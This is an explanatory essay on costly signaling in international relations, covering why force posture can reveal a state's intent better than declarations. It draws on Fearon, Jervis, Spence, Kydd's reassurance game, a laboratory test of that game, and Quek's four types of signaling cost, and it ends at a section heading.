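# Why force posture can be a more credible signal of intent than declarations

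## Why a rival discounts statements of peaceful intent

Costly signaling is a theory of how one party can learn what another intends when the other has reasons to lie. Scholars of international relations use it to explain why a rival's armed forces can be better evidence of its aims than its speeches. They argue that a government reveals its aims through the forces it builds, deploys, gives up or cannot easily recall, because a government with different aims would not have accepted the same sacrifices. Much of this literature goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats in the 1960s. It has mostly dealt with how a state proves that it will fight, rather than the related and in some ways harder problem of proving that it will not attack.

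A government that wants only to be left alone and one that would attack its neighbor if it saw a good chance both gain if the neighbor thinks them peaceful. The first avoids prompting the neighbor to arm against it, and the second can attack before the neighbor is ready. Both therefore announce that they are peaceful, in much the same words, and the neighbor still does not know which kind of government it is facing.

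Game theorists call a state's hidden aims its *type*. A peaceful type wants only security, while an aggressive type would attack or exploit a rival if it could. *Intent* is what the state would do with its forces in a particular situation, so it depends on both type and opportunity. *Force posture* means what forces a state has, where they are, how ready they are and what they are equipped to do. A statement is *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. The two types *pool* when they act alike, so that the action reveals nothing about type, and *separate* when they act differently, so that the action reveals the type.

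Under pooling, peaceful and aggressive governments make the same promise of peace, so a neighbor learns nothing from it. Suppose the neighbor starts out thinking there is a 60 percent chance that it faces a peaceful type, and suppose both types are certain to declare peaceful aims. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a peaceful type given the declaration is 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1), which is still 0.6. If aggressive governments made the declaration only half the time, the chance would rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, and the declaration would be informative. But an aggressive government has no reason to withhold a statement that helps it and has no drawback. It would withhold the statement only if making it carried a burden that a peaceful government would accept and an aggressive one would not.

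### Why governments cannot simply ask

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave this problem its standard form. It starts from the premise that war is wasteful. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that costs each side $20. War is then worth $30 to each (half of 100, minus 20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If rational leaders still fight, something must keep them from finding such a split. One possible obstacle is private information: each side knows things about its own strength and *resolve*, meaning its willingness to fight over the issue, that the other does not. But private information alone doesn't explain why they fight, because they could avoid war by telling each other what they know.

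Fearon argues that rivals discount each other's statements because states have incentives to misrepresent their intentions. In his model, state B announces which interests it would fight for, state A decides how much to take, and B then gives way or goes to war. If the announcement itself changes nobody's payoffs, A takes the same amount whatever B says (leaving aside equilibria in which A picks its demand at random), and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. This is because B would make any announcement that persuaded A to take less, whether or not it was true, so A would have no reason to act on it.

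Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not stand for Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but a government that meant to back down would have said the same thing, and it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

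That case concerns resolve. In *reassurance*, which means persuading a rival that one will not attack or exploit it, a state is tempted instead to play down its willingness to fight. Fearon also mentions this incentive, and the same crisis illustrates it. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, knew that Berlin had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. He also knew that disclosing this would make Germany look like the aggressor, which might lose him Social Democratic support and harden British opinion. So he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference to mediate the dispute. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. Historians still disagree about how far Berlin wanted the war, but on any account its talk of mediation was a poor guide to its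 actions.

An honest government may also be unable to prove what it says. Before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan knew that its army and navy were better than Russia thought, and it would have settled for a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

In Fearon's account, an announcement can change a rival's assessment if it is costly to make. Fearon lists five common ways to make it costly: building weapons, mobilizing troops, keeping troops in a foreign country, signing alliance treaties, and creating domestic political costs for going back on one's word. The first three are changes in force posture.

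### Signals, indices and the security dilemma

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, divided evidence about an actor into signals and *indices* in his 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. As the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* summarizes it, an actor can send signals "on the cheap," while indices are too costly to fake or too bound up with what the actor fundamentally is. Jervis's signals are close to what later literature calls cheap talk. That literature uses *costly signal* for an action meant to inform a rival, which is credible because a state with different aims would find it too costly. An index need not be meant to inform anyone. For example, a country's railway gauge is evidence about how easily foreign armies could use its tracks.

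Posture is imperfect evidence of intent because precautions can look like preparations for attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic analysis of the *security dilemma*, in which a state that arms to protect itself often makes others less safe, even when nobody wants a war. A British navy large enough to keep the shipping lanes open was also large enough to raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. A state that feared it might build its own fleet, which would look hostile to Britain. The severity of the dilemma depends heavily on whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, and if defense is at least as effective as attack, a state that wants only security can buy defensive forces, while an aggressor must buy offensive ones. Posture then reveals which type a state is and gives warning of an attack. If observers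 cannot tell the difference, both types buy the same weapons, and posture, like speeches, does not reveal which is which. Jervis thought the distinction rough but usable. Forts cannot invade, for example, but they can support aggression elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected Hitler's forts to keep France out and so free Germany to act in Central Europe. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, sets a stricter condition: states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

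The quantity of a state's arms can matter as much as their kind. In January 1939 Mussolini assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked of its further armaments, "what then did she want them for?" Chamberlain was right about Germany, but Jervis, who recounts the exchange, warns that such inferences are especially prone to error, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others and so misread the arms that others buy in response.

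### The short range of the German fleet

The battle fleet that Germany built before the First World War is an attractive example of an index, though the evidence is less tidy than the story. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz intended to threaten the Royal Navy in its home waters, so German shipbuilders gave their battleships heavier armor against British gunfire. The extra weight increased fuel consumption and cut the ships' range. British observers, whom accounts usually place at the Admiralty around 1902, noticed that such ships could not operate beyond the North Sea and concluded that they were meant to fight Britain. The short range resulted from a trade-off between armor and endurance, not from a decision to send London a message. Tirpitz could have disguised the fleet's purpose only by building ships less suited to it.

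The public memorandum that accompanied Germany's Navy Law of 1900 led Germans to expect, among other things, a fleet that would protect their shores against aggression, a purpose any government could claim for any fleet. *The “Risk Fleet”*, in the GHDI archive of German historical documents, reproduces a draft memo that officials in the Imperial Naval Office wrote in February 1900 with Britain in mind. They judged that Germany could not strike at England's weak point, its maritime trade, because cruiser warfare needs fortified overseas bases and England was too far ahead in bases and ships. Tirpitz's alternative was a "risk fleet," a navy large enough for an opponent to fear engaging it. An observer who inferred from the ships that Germany was building against Britain would therefore have been right.

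It is less clear that the British inferred this from the ships' range. The claim about the North Sea is too strong if taken literally. Germany's four Brandenburg-class battleships, completed in the early 1890s, could steam 4,500 nautical miles at ten knots, enough to cross the Atlantic once, but Germany lacked the bases to fight at that distance. Short range is also ambiguous. Jervis treats naval forces with very short range as fit only for coastal defense, which is nearly the opposite of the Admiralty's reading in the story. The archival article *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* records that in 1899 a British naval attaché described the poor radius of French cruisers as "one of the great weaknesses of the French Navy", not as a clue to French aims. Range became evidence about Germany only together with other facts, such as the ships' heavy armor and their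 home ports across the North Sea from Britain.

The date is also uncertain. Many historians now hold that France and Russia remained the Admiralty's chief concern until 1906. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat* disputes this, arguing that British naval intelligence had by then formed a low opinion of both navies, which left the Admiralty free to think about Germany. Some senior figures, including the director of naval intelligence, Reginald Custance, and the First Lord, Selborne, were already turning their attention to Germany between 1900 and 1904. Some officials could therefore plausibly have held this reading in 1902, but it is much less likely to have been settled Admiralty doctrine.

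Even if Britain correctly concluded that the German fleet was built to make it hesitate, it could not tell whether Germany planned to attack or feared a British attack, since such a fleet would suit either government equally well. Grey saw only danger in it. He reasoned that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was directed against Britain, but the British overlooked the threat their own navy posed to German trade and colonies. Yarhi-Milo argues that observers' personal biases and organizational interests influence which indicators they find credible.

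### When words do inform

Cheap talk can matter in some bargaining settings, which Fearon never denied, and frequent enough dealings can support a reputation. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, goes further and argues that private threats between adversaries regularly carry information, even with no audience and no direct cost.

Trager opens with an exchange from the fall of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Bismarck's government answered, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be contrary to German interests. It moved no troops and made no public commitment, and its wording was too vague to put much of its reputation at stake. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

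In Trager's explanation, a threatened state can give in or stand firm, but it can also look for new allies, build arms, mobilize or strike first. A government that makes a threat knows that it may provoke these reactions and damage the relationship, so one that cares little about the issue has good reason to keep quiet. A threat made despite these risks is therefore evidence that the government cares about the issue. Trager distinguishes this from a costly signal. If sending a message costs $100, the message is a costly signal. If sending it is free, but a listener who believes it will take $100 from the sender, the message is technically costless, though the sender has just as strong a reason not to lie.

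This mechanism does much less to make a promise of peace credible. A threat brings trouble on the speaker if the listener believes it, whereas a believed reassurance leads the rival to arm less and watch less closely. An aggressive government wants that at least as much as a peaceful one does. In Trager's model, a highly resolved state also sometimes hides its resolve, even when speaking up would have avoided a war, because it hopes to catch the other side unprepared. A listener should therefore expect mild language from a government that means to fight as well as from one that does not.

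Reputation can make friendly words more believable. Anne Sartori argues, as Trager summarizes it, that a state caught bluffing will be believed less next time, so it hesitates to mislead even in private. Scholars dispute whether states earn such reputations (Jervis argued for the mechanism in 1970 and was criticizing it by 1984). Trager thinks the diplomatic record supports the mechanism but denies that it explains what happened in 1876. Applied to reassurance, the argument suggests that a rival has some reason to believe "we will not attack" from a government that has long kept its word and has many future bargains to protect. The restraint is weakest where the rival most needs it, in a government that expects one successful attack to settle the matter and leave it with little need for anyone's trust.

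Force posture and declarations are both imperfect evidence of intent. Hostile statements can tell a rival a good deal, as can statements from a government with a reputation for honesty. Statements are close to their least informative when a government already under suspicion promises peace. In that case posture can be more credible, provided a peaceful government could accept the consequences of adopting it and an aggressive one could not.

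## What a signal must cost to tell a peaceful state from an aggressive one

Two inequalities express that condition. Suppose a state can take some visible action, and its rival will treat it as peaceful if it does and as aggressive if it does not. For each type, let the gain be how much better off the state is when the rival believes it to be peaceful. Let the cost be everything the state gives up by taking the action, including money, security and missed opportunities. The action separates the types if

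- the peaceful type's gain is at least as large as its cost, and
- the aggressive type's gain is smaller than its cost.

If an action costs a peaceful state more than it gains, even that state has no reason to take it. If the action is worthwhile for both peaceful and aggressive states, both take it and the rival learns nothing. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) points out that a credible signal need not cost an honest sender anything, as long as it would be costly to a dishonest one.

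### Spence's job applicants

The condition on a signal's cost comes from labor economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can tell good applicants from bad ones when they cannot observe productivity before hiring. Spence took the words "signal" and "index" from Jervis, using "index" for an observable trait that a person cannot change and "signal" for one that a person can. Education is a signal because applicants can choose how much of it to get.

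In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost the more productive group *y*/2 and the less productive group *y*, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Reaching the threshold then raises any worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers will stay below it if *y*\* is more than 1, and the more productive will reach it if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups and confirms employers' assumption that educated workers are more productive.

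*Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) gives the general condition for a threshold that separates two groups. Dividing the gain from being believed by each group's cost per unit of the signal gives two values, and the threshold must lie between them. If the signal cost both groups the same, the values would be equal and no threshold would work.

Separation can be wasteful. Employers learn no more from a threshold of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but the higher threshold costs productive workers more. They may even be worse off than if nobody could signal. If the two groups are the same size and employers cannot tell them apart, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With a threshold of 1.6, productive workers earn 2 and spend 0.8 on education, which leaves them 1.2. A peaceful state can be in the same position, making sacrifices to prove it is peaceful that would be unnecessary if its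 rival were less suspicious.

Spence's employers also hire repeatedly and see how each worker turns out, so they correct their mistakes about what education indicates. A government trying to judge one rival has few comparable cases to learn from, and it could misjudge for years how much an aggressive state would lose by withdrawing.

### Why money proves resolve better than good will

In Spence's example the gains are equal and the costs differ. With threats, the cost can be the same for both types of state while the gains differ. Suppose two states dispute a province, and one of them will hand it over if it believes that the other would fight for it. Being believed is worth 10 to a resolved state, which values the province highly, and 4 to a bluffer, which does not. If mobilizing costs either type 6, a resolved state gains 4 by mobilizing, while a bluffer would lose 2 and so does not mobilize.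 Any uniform cost above 4 and up to 10 would also separate them.

In reassurance, an aggressive state usually gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does. Trust might be worth 10 to a peaceful state, which can spend less on arms and worry less about being attacked, and 25 to an aggressive state, which also gets an unprepared rival. If a signal of good will requires a sacrifice of 6, both states will send it. Raising the sacrifice to 11 makes matters worse, because only the aggressive state would still send the signal, and a rival that understood these values would take it as a sign of aggression.

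The signal must therefore cost an aggressive state more than a peaceful one. Suppose that disbanding an invasion force costs a peaceful state 4, because it loses some protection, and an aggressive state 30, because it loses the means to carry out its plans. The peaceful state disbands the force because it gains 10, but the aggressive state refuses because it would gain only 25. The size of the cut also matters. If disbanding half the force cost 2 and 15, the aggressive state would do it too. If disbanding a force three times the original size cost 12 and 90, even the peaceful state would refuse. With these gains, an action of any size can separate the two types only if it costs the aggressive type more than two and a half times what it costs the peaceful one.

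Burning money can prove resolve but may fail to prove good will, because a government that spends a fortune to be believed shows only that it expects belief to be worth a fortune, and an aggressor may expect that more than anyone. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, reaches a similar conclusion from a series of formal models in which one state is growing stronger and the other must decide whether to attack before it is too late. In these models, costs that the rising state pays up front have no strategic value. The rising state can reassure its rival by limiting how much military power it will gain, or by making promises that would be politically damaging to break. These actions work by changing what the state will later be able or willing to do, rather than by revealing its aims. A rival can tolerate some doubt about a state's aims if the state can no longer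 act on aggressive ones.

The gains of 10 and 25 are illustrative, and trust is not always worth more to an aggressor. As Yoder notes, the greediest states in models of reassurance consistently don't pretend to be peaceful. They want so much that they would rather pursue it immediately and face opposition. The aggressive states that are hard to identify have more moderate ambitions and enough patience to wait.

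### Evidence that falls short of proof

Real signals rarely separate peaceful states from aggressive ones completely. Some peaceful governments will be too nervous to withdraw their troops, and some aggressive ones will lose little by withdrawing or will value being trusted enough to accept the loss. A withdrawal can still be informative, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should change an observer's estimate of a state's intent.

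Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival is peaceful. If all peaceful states and 95 percent of aggressive ones would give a speech about peace, hearing one raises that chance only to 0.31. If 80 percent of peaceful states and 10 percent of aggressive ones would withdraw their forces from the border, seeing a withdrawal raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 0.77.

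How much an action changes the observer's estimate depends on the ratio of the two rates. Peaceful states are eight times as likely as aggressive ones to withdraw, but barely more likely to give the speech. The result is therefore sensitive to the observer's guess about how many aggressive states would withdraw. If the guess is 40 percent rather than 10 percent, a withdrawal raises the chance that the rival is peaceful only to 0.46. Under the original rates, that chance falls to 0.09 if the rival keeps its forces in place when it could have withdrawn them.

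Whether 0.77 is enough depends on what the observer would lose by being wrong. The observer must also show restraint before it can benefit from a peaceful rival, and the rival will try to read that restraint as a signal. Neither inequality accounts for this, because both assume the observer doesn't need to prove its own intentions.

### Kydd's reassurance game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the standard model of two states that doubt each other. Its central result, given in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

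The game has two rounds. Each state knows its own type but not the other's, and *trust*, written *t*, is the probability it gives to the other being peaceful. In the first round both states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, say by keeping their forces back, or to defect, say by arming. Each then sees what the other did and revises its trust, and they choose again. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a weight, α. A small α means that the states begin with something minor. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the two types with these payoffs:

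| Outcome for the state | Peaceful type | Aggressive type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Being exploited hurts peaceful and aggressive states equally. But when the other state cooperates, a peaceful state would rather cooperate in return, while an aggressive one would rather exploit it.

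In the second round, an aggressive state always defects because there is no later round for its choice to affect. A peaceful state cooperates if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other state will.

In the first round, with trust at 0.3 and α at 1, suppose that peaceful states cooperate and aggressive ones defect. A peaceful state can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 in this round from cooperating and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 from defecting, so it gives up 0.4 by cooperating. In return, it has a 0.3 chance of finding a peaceful partner and earning 2 in the second round, which is worth 0.6, so it cooperates. An aggressive state can expect −0.4 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so it would give up 1 by cooperating. In return, it would get a 0.3 chance of exploiting a trusting partner in the second round, which is also worth 0.6. Because that is less than 1, it defects and reveals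 that it is aggressive.

With trust at 0.3, the signal separates the two types only when the stakes, α, are between 0.6 and 1.5. If α is 0.5, the costs fall to 0.2 for the peaceful state and 0.5 for the aggressive one, which is low enough for the aggressive state to pose as peaceful. If α is 2, they rise to 0.8 and 2, and even the peaceful state won't risk cooperating.

The same calculation works for any level of trust *t* below one half. As in Spence's example, both types gain the same amount from being believed, here 2*t*, but their costs differ. Cooperating costs the peaceful type α(1 − 2*t*) and the aggressive type α, so separation requires α to lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

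Other stakes and levels of trust lead to different behavior. When trust is high and first-round stakes are low, both types cooperate at first, and aggressive states defect once the stakes rise. When trust is low and first-round stakes are high, all states defect in both rounds. When both are low, aggressive states sometimes cooperate, so cooperation is only partial evidence of peaceful intent, to be weighed by Bayes' rule. At every combination of trust and stakes, there is also an equilibrium in which all states defect in both rounds because each expects the others to. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better, but it means that the right stakes make reassurance possible without guaranteeing it.

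Kydd uses his model to answer offensive realists, who argue that states can hardly ever be confident of one another's intentions and must prepare for the worst. Critics of reassurance such as Montgomery describe a "Goldilocks problem": a gesture safe enough for a frightened peaceful state gives up so little that an aggressive state can copy it, and a gesture that gives up too much for an aggressive state to copy is too dangerous to make. In Kydd's model, some gesture between these extremes always works. He writes in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that peaceful states can find suitable signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with."

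The formula supports that claim, but the range of α that separates the types can be narrow. With trust at 0.1, α must be between 0.2 and 0.25. With trust at 0.01, it must be between 0.02 and about 0.0204. An aggressive state loses more by cooperating than a peaceful one does because it gives up the chance to exploit a peaceful partner. When both sides are nearly sure that the other is aggressive, that chance is tiny, so cooperation looks almost equally bad to both types. Governments cannot measure stakes so finely, and they cannot always start small. If the only available first step is as important as what follows (α = 1), peaceful states will not take it unless trust is at least 0.25.

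### Testing the game in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each game, two randomly paired players learned their own types and the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second round, a peaceful player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a partner, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if exploited. An aggressive player instead earned $1 for exploiting a partner and 67 cents if both cooperated, with the other payoffs unchanged. First-round payoffs were these amounts multiplied by an α of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how confident they were.

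The researchers designed the experiment to favor cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that every pair of peaceful players would cooperate in the second round. They reasoned that failure under easy conditions would be stronger evidence against the theory than failure under hard ones. They had also run preliminary trials using only the lowest level of trust, in which cooperation fell far below the predictions.

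The players responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd expected. As the first-round stakes, α, rose, aggressive players soon stopped cooperating in that round, with a sharp drop between 0.2 and 0.4, while peaceful players' cooperation held steady up to 0.6 and then declined. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when α was 0.2 and nearly 85 percent when it was 2. Players trusted a partner's cooperative move more when it had been riskier. Pairs of peaceful players did best in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

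But peaceful players cooperated much less than the model predicts. Averaged over the three levels of trust, mutual cooperation between them peaked at just over 40 percent. Even with trust at two thirds, it never exceeded 54 percent, although the model predicts that all such pairs would cooperate. With trust at one third, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at stakes (α) between 0.4 and 1. Separation at this level of trust requires an α between about 0.67 and 2, so it should have been fairly easy in part of that range. The failures therefore can't be explained by a shortage of stakes at which separation is possible.

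Excessive suspicion explains some of the peaceful players' defections. Peaceful players defected in the first round 43 percent of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more, even allowing for how other people actually played. With high trust and an α of 0.6, for example, a peaceful player could expect 91 cents from cooperating first and 65 cents from defecting. Yoder and Haynes compared peaceful players who defected against their own interest with those who cooperated. After seeing a partner cooperate, the defectors raised their trust by 0.19 on average and the cooperators by 0.25. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators. Some defectors may have disliked risk, but that would not explain their less accurate guesses.

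The experiment is better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size, because students playing for small sums may be more careless or less frightened than governments. The players also all knew the payoffs of both types and the exact chance of meeting each, whereas a real government has to estimate how much an aggressive rival would lose by holding back. Still, the results count against the idea that well-chosen stakes make initial distrust unimportant.

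### Why good will is harder to prove than resolve

Yoder compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to win concessions by proving its resolve and exaggerating how far its aims conflict with its rival's. A state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival thinks their aims might be compatible and could otherwise protect itself in ways that hurt the state, such as by arming or containing it. Yoder argues that proving good will is systematically harder than proving resolve, partly because shifts in power affect the two in opposite ways.

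A rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its intentions, because opposition now could stop its rise and it will have a better chance of getting its way later. Suppose the aggressive state in the earlier example expects to be far more powerful in ten years, so that a decade of trust is worth 40 to it instead of 25. It would now gain more from that trust than the 30 it would lose by disbanding its invasion force, so disbanding no longer shows that a state is peaceful. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had shown no significant wish to overturn the international order, but American observers knew that even a China with such a wish would have cooperated to avoid containment and keep its economy growing.

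A rising state's threats are more believable. If a state is willing to fight over an issue while it is weak, it will be at least as willing when it is strong. A rising state that doesn't care much about the issue has little reason to bluff, since it can back down now and raise the matter again later. A declining state's threats are a weaker guide to what it will do in future, but this hardly matters to a rising rival, which can make concessions and wait.

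Fuerst is more optimistic about rising states. In his models, they can often avert a preventive attack because they have strong incentives to limit their own gains in power. He argues that West Germany limited its gains in this way between 1949 and 1955, and that its policy encouraged France to accept limited German rearmament. The two positions are compatible because Yoder asks whether cooperation reveals a rising state's aims, while Fuerst's rising states reassure others by reducing what they could do with their new power.

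Honest states also give up more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. A leader can threaten war in public, knowing that voters would punish backing down. A leader who means to fight loses nothing by this, so resolved states can make their threats as strong as possible, and a half-hearted threat looks like a bluff. A resolved state even partly recovers the money it spends on troops, because they will help it if war comes. A peaceful state that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable, both to the rival it is trying to reassure and to anyone else. Many peaceful states will therefore offer only small gestures, which aggressive states can copy. Leaders also cannot count on voters to enforce a promise of restraint. Publics are often hawkish, and experiments have found that people punish leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or do not punish them at all.

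An observer may also be unable to tell which goal a state's behavior serves. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control over shipping. The first two worry the United States much less than the others, so China has reason to emphasize them whatever its real motive. Nazi Germany similarly presented its expansion in the 1930s as reuniting ethnic Germans. In bargaining, however, states have reason to be frank about their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most. In the 1960s the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more convincing.

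Yoder describes ways in which the state receiving the signals can make them more informative. One is to apply limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that an aggressive state gains less by pretending to be peaceful. Suppose this policy cuts the value of being trusted from 25 to 15 for an aggressive state and from 10 to 8 for a peaceful one. If a signal costs the aggressive state 20 and the peaceful one 4, only the peaceful state now gains by sending it, whereas both would have gained before. Another way is to withdraw from a region and see whether the rising state moves in. An aggressive state gives up more by holding back when nobody is in its way, so restraint becomes better evidence of peaceful intent. But the withdrawing state has to give up its position before it finds out, and may not be able to recover it if the rival turns out to be aggressive.

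## Four ways a military move can be costly

The costs of military moves arise at different times and under different conditions, and this affects what a rival can conclude from them. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for a leader to back up a threat or other commitment. A leader who *sinks costs*, for example by mobilizing troops, spends money now and cannot get it back. A leader who *ties hands* incurs costs later, and only for failing to follow through. Fearon's main example of tying hands is the *audience cost*, the political punishment a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment.

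Fearon modeled each method as a game between a state that wants to defend some interest and a rival that may challenge it. Leaders do not bluff in either game, so those who sink costs or tie their hands also fight if challenged. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they bear a sunk cost even if the threat works but incur no audience cost unless they back down. Tying their hands also makes war more likely, because they can no longer back down easily if the rival challenges them anyway. Fearon noted as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the games does not always hold in practice.

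Scholars dispute how often leaders really tie their hands. Reiter argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) that they avoid it, because a leader who cannot back down may end up in the wrong war, and nuclear weapons make that mistake intolerable. Yoder, drawing on Fearon's article, identifies a further problem for reassurance, which is that audience costs fall on the leader who made the commitment, and leaders change. A rival that worries about what a state will do in twenty years therefore has little reason to count on audience costs.

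### When a state pays, and on what condition

Of Fearon's two kinds of cost, sunk costs come early, whatever the state does later, while tied-hands costs come late and depend on what it does. Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that timing and dependence on later actions can also combine in two other ways.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The final cost depends on whether the state keeps its word |
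|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| It pays later | Installment cost | Tied-hands cost |

An *installment cost* is one that the state will pay over time whatever it does later, such as the upkeep of a base. The rival has to judge whether the payments will continue. Sometimes the state has to keep paying because stopping would cost more. If it can simply stop, it may also need to tie its hands to convince others that it will keep paying.

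A *reducible cost* is one that the state incurs now and recovers, wholly or partly, if it keeps its word. Quek describes three ways this can happen when a state threatens war. The state may prepay some of the expenses of the war, for instance by buying weapons that it would need anyway. It may make the war less painful by building bomb shelters or moving people away from the border. Or its leaders may accept unpopularity now, for example by raising taxes for defense, knowing that a war would vindicate them. None of these steps has to improve the state's chance of winning.

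Quek uses reducible costs to explain why cheap gestures of little military value sometimes seem to impress a rival, a puzzle that Jervis raised in 1970. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received the hospital report shortly before he wrote to Kennedy on 26 October to propose a settlement. Spare hospital beds make a war less terrible for the side that has them, even though they do not win battles. Their influence on Khrushchev is hard to judge, because the same batch of intelligence included news that American forces had gone to the second-highest level of alert and a journalist's tip that Washington was about to intervene in Cuba.

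### Revealing aims and changing incentives

A cost can reveal what a state already wants, and it can also change what the state will want to do later. Suppose an aggressive state has promised peace but would gain 20 by attacking, and that it has also accepted a cost of 30.

- If the cost is sunk, or due in installments, the state loses 30 whether it attacks or not. Attacking leaves it at −10 and keeping the peace leaves it at −30, so it attacks.
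- If its hands are tied, it pays the 30 only if it attacks. Attacking leaves it at −10 and keeping the peace leaves it at 0, so it keeps the peace.
- If the cost is fully reducible, it has already paid the 30 and gets all of it back by keeping the peace. The totals are again −10 and 0, so it keeps the peace.

Sunk and installment costs can therefore reassure a rival only by showing that the state is not aggressive. If the rival is wrong to think that an aggressive state would never have accepted a cost of 30 to be trusted, these costs do not protect it from attack. Tied-hands and reducible costs protect the rival even if it has misjudged the state's aims, as long as the state would lose more than it gained by attacking.

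That protection depends on other people, because somebody has to inflict a tied-hands cost and somebody has to hold whatever the state will recover. The enemy filled both roles in an example Reiter mentions from the Peloponnesian War, when belligerents exchanged hostages to support a peace agreement. Each side gave up its people at once and knew that if it broke the agreement, the enemy would kill them.

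The two kinds of cost differ when a threat succeeds, which the example doesn't show. If the rival gives way, a state with tied hands loses nothing, but a state that has prepaid for a war doesn't get the money back, because the war never happens. Even so, Altman and Quek, whose research Yoder cites, find that reducible costs are far more common in international relations than pure sunk costs. Yoder finds reducible costs mainly in threats rather than promises of peace.

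### One base, several kinds of cost

Real deployments combine these costs. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Long-range missiles make the weapons there militarily unnecessary, but the base can still show that the United States is willing to defend its host. Construction is a sunk cost. According to Quek, the special facilities for holding nuclear weapons at existing local air bases cost a total of $384 million. Upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates it by spreading the projected ten-year cost of the whole American arsenal, $494 billion, evenly over 3,800 warheads and assuming that a base holds 20 of them, which gives about $260 million per base per year. Even if a single base had accounted for the entire $384 million, its upkeep would exceed that within eighteen months.

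The upkeep estimate probably overstates what the signal costs. It assigns each warhead in Europe an equal share of spending on the whole arsenal, much of which the United States would still have to pay if it brought the warheads home. A careful rival would count only the money Washington could save by withdrawing them, plus burdens that do not appear in a budget, such as the risk of an accident or of losing control of a weapon. In August 2007 the U.S. Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours while flying them across the United States.

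The mix of costs also changes over time. When Washington announces a base, it has spent almost nothing, and a rival has to judge whether it will build the base and pay to run it. Once the base exists, the construction money is gone and is evidence only of past commitment. The continuing payments are better evidence of present commitment, although Washington could stop them. Closing the base would itself be expensive, which gives the rival some reason to expect the payments to continue. If the United States has publicly promised to defend the host country, abandoning it would also damage America's reputation, which is a tied-hands cost.

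### Mobilization makes fighting more attractive

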